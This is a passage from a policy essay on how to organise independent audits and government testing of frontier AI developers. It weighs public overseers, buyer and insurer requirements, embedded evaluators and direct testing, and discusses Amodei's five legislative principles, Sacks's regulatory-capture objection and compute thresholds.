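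Finally, a government that can block models could use that power to punish a company whose politics it dislikes, or to demand changes unrelated to safety. An audit duty gives officials much less power than a licensing system, because the auditor reports her findings and does not decide whether the company may operate. If officials can block a model, they should have to give reasons that a court can review. The power could still be abused, because the most sensitive evidence may be secret and the court may defer to the government on national security.

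### Four ways to organise the checking

Governments can choose among several designs, or combine them.

| Design | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public body that oversees auditors | Can license, assign and recheck them | Needs expert staff and protection from political and industry pressure |
| Requirements from government buyers and insurers | Can start without a general AI law | Misses companies that don't need the contract or the policy |
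| Evaluators placed inside developers | See problems as they happen | May come to share the company's outlook |
| Direct government testing | Can use secret knowledge of threats, and no developer pays the tester | Examines the model more than the company |

A public overseer could apply the lessons of Gujarat most directly, and Anthropic proposed something close to this in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Industry's role in setting standards should be limited, because a developer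 that helps write the criteria can steer them towards what it already does well.

Buyers and insurers could require audits sooner. A government department could refuse to buy a model unless an approved auditor had examined its developer. Most developers would pay for a $2 million audit to win a $500 million contract. But the department could easily require an audit of only the product it buys and overlook the unreleased models that the developer's employees use. Insurers care mainly about the losses their policies cover.

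Embedded evaluators can notice things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May 2026 might have pressed managers to act on the early warning that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. But embedded evaluators also socialise with the people they evaluate, and Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, although Gujarat's old rules already included rotation and the auditors there still reported falsely.

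Direct government testing avoids the problem of who pays, but it depends on how many experts the government employs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to test models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. For example, if the centre had two teams, each test took the full 30 days allowed, and three developers submitted models in the same week, the third could release its model untested. The Institute also thinks government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, given that there are only about five frontier developers.

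The most promising arrangement for frontier developers is an overseer that assigns private auditors and rechecks their work, plus government tests for the few abilities that require secret knowledge. Embedded evaluators could give the auditors evidence but should not write the final opinion. No country has tried this arrangement with AI, so a first law should require a public review after two or three years.

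### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for compulsory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

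1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. Officials could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined legal process.
3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices and risk controls.
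4. A much more capable model would have to wait before developers could use it to improve the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three principles would require government tests, continuous access for outsiders and approval to train a model, none of which the Illinois law requires. The last two would limit speed, which goes well beyond auditing, so a legislator could support compulsory audits but reject those two principles.

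Amodei argues that voluntary action can't work even if most companies behave well, because one careless company is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. These steps are much weaker than the proposed law, and Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

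David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but Sacks uses it for rules that large companies can afford and that keep smaller rivals out. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the costs would be too high for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

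This argument depends on whom the law would cover. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He expects it to cover start-ups, perhaps because some could afford that much computing. If a chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the same training would cost about $2.4 million after five years.

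The lower computing threshold also has a good rationale, because the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations may miss some of the most capable models. Legislators could keep the lower threshold and add a minimum revenue, as Illinois does, which would answer most of Sacks's objection. AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. That is a good reason to test such models, but a yearly audit of a start-up's management would do little to control copies that people have already downloaded.

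It is fair to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, because the company competes with others the rules would bind and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But a law that let officials block Anthropic's own models and put evaluators in its offices would also seriously burden Anthropic, so self-interest does not fully explain the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also worries about the industry's influence. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks why a company that is winning the race should help decide its pace. Both criticisms support having a public body, rather than the developers, set the thresholds and choose the auditors.

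Sacks's alternative is to let product liability discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Officials would not approve models in advance, and a company would pay if its product caused harm. This approach suits losses like the online shop's, where somebody can trace a $40,000 refund to a faulty agent. It works less well when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, since a developer worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage. Liability and audits can also support each other, because an auditor's records could help a victim prove that a company knew about a fault.

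Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton the Trump administration would veto any regulation, and Congress probably would not have the votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.
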